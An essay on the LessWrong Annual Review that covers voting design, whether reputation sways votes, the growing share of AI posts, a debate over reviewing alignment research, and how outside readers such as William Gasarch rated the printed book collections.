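It seems fair for people choosing essays for a public book to care about whose work it promotes. But the team also wanted the results to show what users thought of each post, and nobody can tell from a score of −140 whether the idea is any good. Raemon wanted the community to be able to keep a post out of the book for reputational reasons and still evaluate it clearly.

Raemon therefore proposed making the next vote more like a survey. Voters would say whether they had thought about a post's ideas in the past year, whether the ideas seemed important, and what they thought of the reasoning. They would separately say whether the post belonged in a public book or in a journal for readers who already knew the background.

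It is unconfirmed whether the team ever tried this survey. The closest thing in LessWrong's list of Review posts is a set of polls from January 2021, in which users could give their credence in 26 claims from the 2019 Review. Unlike a single score, polls like these can show which part of a post people doubt, but the page got only two comments.

### Do well-known authors win too easily?

It is harder to show that a good reputation wins votes than that a terrible one loses them. Yudkowsky's "Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization", which came third in the 2018 Review, may have benefited from his reputation. The essay compares the rules that hold a society together to the valid steps of a mathematical proof. Raemon (2020), in *Please Critique Things for the Review!*, thought it made some unjustified claims. Jacob Falkovich (2020), in *LessWrong Best of 2018*, called it the underwhelming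 essay of its volume because the comparison seemed true but not new.

Yudkowsky's standing as the site's founder may have helped the essay. But one reviewer found it "deeply sad" that so many people needed to link to it. If people did link to it that often, voters may just have rewarded something they used.

Abram Demski's "Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation", an essay on logic and probability, came sixth. Falkovich found it too technical and read an illustrated introduction to related work instead. William Gasarch, a University of Maryland computer scientist who reviewed the whole 2018 collection, wanted to shout "Does it Work? Can you test it?" (Gasarch (2022), *Review of A Map that Reflects the Territory*). Under Falkovich's review, a commenter who appears to be Demski expected such reactions to be common and wondered whether the people who voted for the essay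 had really read it. The scores would look the same whether those voters were specialists who got a lot out of it or people who trusted a respected researcher.

The success of one newcomer is some evidence against the prestige theory. A user called alkjash first posted on LessWrong in January 2018 and wrote three of the ten essays in that year's volume on epistemology. Alkjash had two years to become known before the vote, but largely through posts like these. The top 15 posts in the 2018 Review came from 12 authors, none of whom had more than two.

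The 2024 results were more concentrated. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, came first and had six posts in the top 50. Voters may have been loyal to a favourite author, Carlsmith may have had an unusually good year, or the same readers may have followed several connected essays and liked them all. Raemon's idea of an author-blind review would be the obvious way to find out, but it would be hard to run with posts most voters have already read.

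### How much of the collection is about AI?

Of the top 50 posts in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, 24 are mainly about AI systems, the companies that build them, or the risks they pose. The count rises to 27 if it includes two posts on natural abstractions (the theory that different minds will arrive at similar concepts) and "We don't trade with ants", which is about whether powerful AIs would trade with humans.

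The share of AI posts was lower at the start. The team classed 20 of the 75 posts on the 2018 ballot as about AI, including 6 of the top 15.

Most of the concentration on AI probably comes from what people write and nominate rather than from the final vote. Counted by the same rule, at least 21 of the 50 posts that just missed the 2023 collection are also about AI, so AI posts were only slightly more common above the cutoff than below it.

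In 2020 some users made the opposite complaint, that alignment posts didn't quite count as LessWrong's own achievements because they were hard to follow and the Alignment Forum was partly a separate site. Raemon thought the progress on alignment was enough to justify the relaunched LessWrong's existence. Specialists' preferences also differed from everyone else's. Alignment Forum users put "Are Minimal Circuits Daemon-Free?", a technical question about whether efficient AI systems could contain hidden goals, in their overall top ten, but it missed the main top 15.

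A growing share of AI posts is weak evidence of fashion, because people also write more about a subject when it becomes more important. Better evidence would be winning posts that readers later regretted voting for. The Review can't provide much of this evidence, because it takes place only one to two years after a post appears, and an intellectual fashion can easily last longer. Asking people to vote again on the winners from 2018 would show which ones they still value.

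### Who should judge alignment research?

In February 2020 Raemon suggested holding a separate review for alignment research, which might include work published outside the Alignment Forum. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley replied, "I don't want this."

The researcher divided the field, by their own admission "uncharitably", into the "MIRI-rationalist" approach (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded) and everyone else. The two groups disagreed about what counts as good work, how to publish it, and how much theory is worth compared with experiments. The researcher thought the Alignment Forum mostly represented the MIRI side. By their count, its participants included two people from CHAI, one from OpenAI's safety team and one from DeepMind's. If the forum's users rated the other group's research, the researcher expected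 little correlation between the ratings and the research's usefulness, a bit as if biologists decided which physics papers to publish.

The researcher was especially worried about newcomers, who might use the results to choose between working at CHAI, OpenAI or DeepMind. A non-expert who sees 50 experts on one side of an argument and one on the other should usually believe the 50, even if the one sounds convincing. The researcher also thought people rarely abandon the first worldview they adopt, and had met people interested in CHAI's kind of work who had already absorbed ideas from the other side.

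Another user found this strange and asked why people who shared MIRI's outlook shouldn't recommend a DeepMind paper to each other if they thought it was valuable. The user argued that anything said in public can mislead non-experts, and that researchers can answer bad ideas with counterarguments. The CHAI researcher was mostly happy with recommendations, but thought rankings and reviews were much more likely to mislead. Counterarguments also took a long time to make, and the researcher's time was limited.

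Raemon pointed out that GiveWell evaluates charities by its own goals, which many charities don't share. The researcher answered that charities should be accountable to their donors, but existential risk research should be accountable to reality. They added that nobody was publicly evaluating these organisations' safety work, so non-experts would give the first ranking some authority whether or not it deserved any.

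That last argument is the strongest, and it also applies to the ordinary Review. Two of the six "books" on the web page that kave announced are "AI Strategy" and "Technical AI Safety", and LessWrong recommends the collections as "a good place to start" for people who want to see its intellectual work. Newcomers therefore get a selection of alignment research chosen by LessWrong's voters anyway. But by 2023 the selection was fairly broad, and the winners included both mathematical theory and experiments on language models, such as "Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector".

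Raemon took the objections seriously and suggested several ways to reduce the harm, such as replacing the ranking with a survey or waiting a decade or more before giving prizes. The researcher would have supported a review by a properly representative group, but expected most people outside the forum to think it wasn't worth their time.

Shimi, Collman and Perret experimented on a smaller scale, reviewing Alignment Forum posts in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* to learn what peer review for alignment might look like. In January 2023 the LessWrong team tried using the Review itself as a test. The team's announcement, *Review AI Alignment posts*, encouraged researchers to review alignment posts from 2021, 88 of which had been nominated.

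Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher mentioned in the announcement, often found alignment writing confused or poorly argued. Shah thought it would help if someone checked the details, but expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether the research was worth doing. Shah also thought reviewers would need to reason better than the authors to fix the problems. A commenter replied that reviewers only needed to make different mistakes. Shah conceded this, but still didn't expect them to catch many errors. Shah already gave authors private feedback, and estimated that writing it for the public might take ten times as much work.

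Another commenter defended the idea, arguing that if the top posts were controversial, it would be useful to publish them with short notes from researchers who disagreed. Shah saw little point in a review that revealed the field was divided, since "We already know this". Researchers did know, but the newcomers the CHAI researcher had worried about might not have known.

The discussion in *Review AI Alignment posts* then turned to a possible journal, which would pay reviewers and aim to return first reviews in two weeks. One user preferred to pay for reviews on LessWrong, so that researchers wouldn't have to follow another publication. Someone else had heard several proposals for journals and conferences, none of which had happened, mostly because people were busy. LessWrong's list of Review posts includes no separate alignment review.

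### Looking for popular posts that were wrong

RobertM, the team member who announced the 2024 Review, titled one part of the announcement "Are we full of bullshit?" Much of what people discuss on LessWrong is hard to test by experiment, and RobertM thought the community needed a way to check whether the posts it had been excited about still made sense.

A commenter replied that the Review was badly designed for this, because it has people look for good posts rather than try to prove popular ones wrong. They compared this to a common mistake in the Wason selection task, a puzzle in which people test a rule by choosing which cards to turn over. Most choose cards that could fit the rule and overlook one that could break it. The commenter proposed an "anti-review" to find posts that had many upvotes and seemed widely loved, but turned out to be false or hopelessly confused. They admitted that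 its social dynamics would be even worse than the Review's.

In reply, a member of the team suggested comparing the posts with the most karma to the Review's results. Posts that were popular at first but did badly in the Review would be the ones people no longer endorsed. If everyone already knew a post had been a fad, it wouldn't matter much that nobody reviewed it. People also occasionally nominate posts they think are bad, to get others to look at them again.

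This comparison would list posts that had faded, but many of them wouldn't be wrong. The post with the most karma in 2018, "Arbital Postmortem", was an account of a failed project and didn't feature in the Review. Readers could have found it interesting and accurate without wanting it in a book. The comparison would also miss the posts that matter most to the commenter's argument, the wrong ones that the community still believes, because those will have both high karma and a good Review result.

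The team also pointed to the well-rated critical reviews that appear beside winning posts. These are a real safeguard, because readers may see a serious objection even when it didn't change the vote. But the critic needs upvotes from the same community that liked the post. Some readers upvote reviews they disagree with, but the safeguard works best for criticism that people already find reasonable.

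A commenter on Raemon's 2020 call for criticism wrote that many LessWrong essays present one or two big ideas without much evidence that a reviewer can check. A critic therefore often has to challenge the author's whole way of thinking and, if the essay is popular, the community's as well, which would be hard to do convincingly. Raemon agreed that such reviews were hard, and suggested that critics could at least list the questions they would want answered before trusting a post. At that point the Review had 82 reviews, 24 of them by authors reviewing their own posts.

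Some criticism does influence voters. In the 2024 results, RobertM named Zack Davis as the reviewer users disagreed with most, and said that at least one of Davis's reviews had influenced RobertM's vote, which few other reviews had done.

RobertM is also "one of the more skeptical members of the team" about the Review. Each year the team argues about whether it is a good use of time and decides to go ahead, though RobertM joked that they may just get too tired of arguing to stop. RobertM still thought the Review was probably worthwhile, especially for people who spend a lot of valuable time on the site and should want to know whether they are spending it well.

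### What readers of the books thought

Few people outside LessWrong have publicly assessed the Review's selections. Gasarch, who reviewed the first two sets of books, is the closest to an independent judge. Gasarch was not completely independent, though, because Habryka gave Gasarch the opportunity to write the reviews, and Pace, who had edited the first set, proofread them.

Gasarch rated 15 of the essays from 2018 excellent, 15 good and 15 "meh", and recommended the books. The volume on alignment had the most "meh" essays, five out of ten. About a third of it discussed one proposal for training AI systems, and Gasarch kept wanting the authors to try it out. LessWrong users explained that the AI of the time wasn't capable enough for that, but Gasarch still didn't think the debate had produced enough interesting results to justify its length.

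Gasarch also found that the authors had their own language and hidden assumptions, and often wished for an example. One essay mentioned a "Hansonian death trap", so Gasarch emailed the economist Robin Hanson, who had never heard of the term. Private vocabulary makes the ideas harder for outsiders to check, though it doesn't make them wrong.

Gasarch (2022), *Review of The Engines of Cognition*, rated the 2019 books higher, with 28 excellent essays and 12 good ones. The summary lists 14 as "meh", but the counts for the individual volumes add up to 19, which puts the share of excellent essays at 47 percent, up from 33. Gasarch again complained that AI essays had too much talk and too little testing, but allowed that the fault might lie with a reader who was impatient and didn't work on AI.

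Falkovich's review is more of an insider's account. It first appeared on Falkovich's blog, Putanumonit (2020), and asked readers to consider reviewing one of Falkovich's own posts in the next Review. Falkovich thought all ten essays were worth reading but doubted that they worked as a book, since a public vote on a single year's posts isn't designed to produce a coherent collection. Falkovich would have preferred essays on one topic from several years, or a volume that Pace had chosen personally. Another LessWrong user, hamnox, also wrote a commentary on the volume.

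An editor could have made a more coherent book, but it would have reflected one person's taste instead of the voters'. Outside readers can't entirely escape the community's influence either. Gasarch wondered why the second set of books had scored so much better than the first. He suspected he had been too harsh on the first set, but added, "Or perhaps I've drank the Kool Aid."
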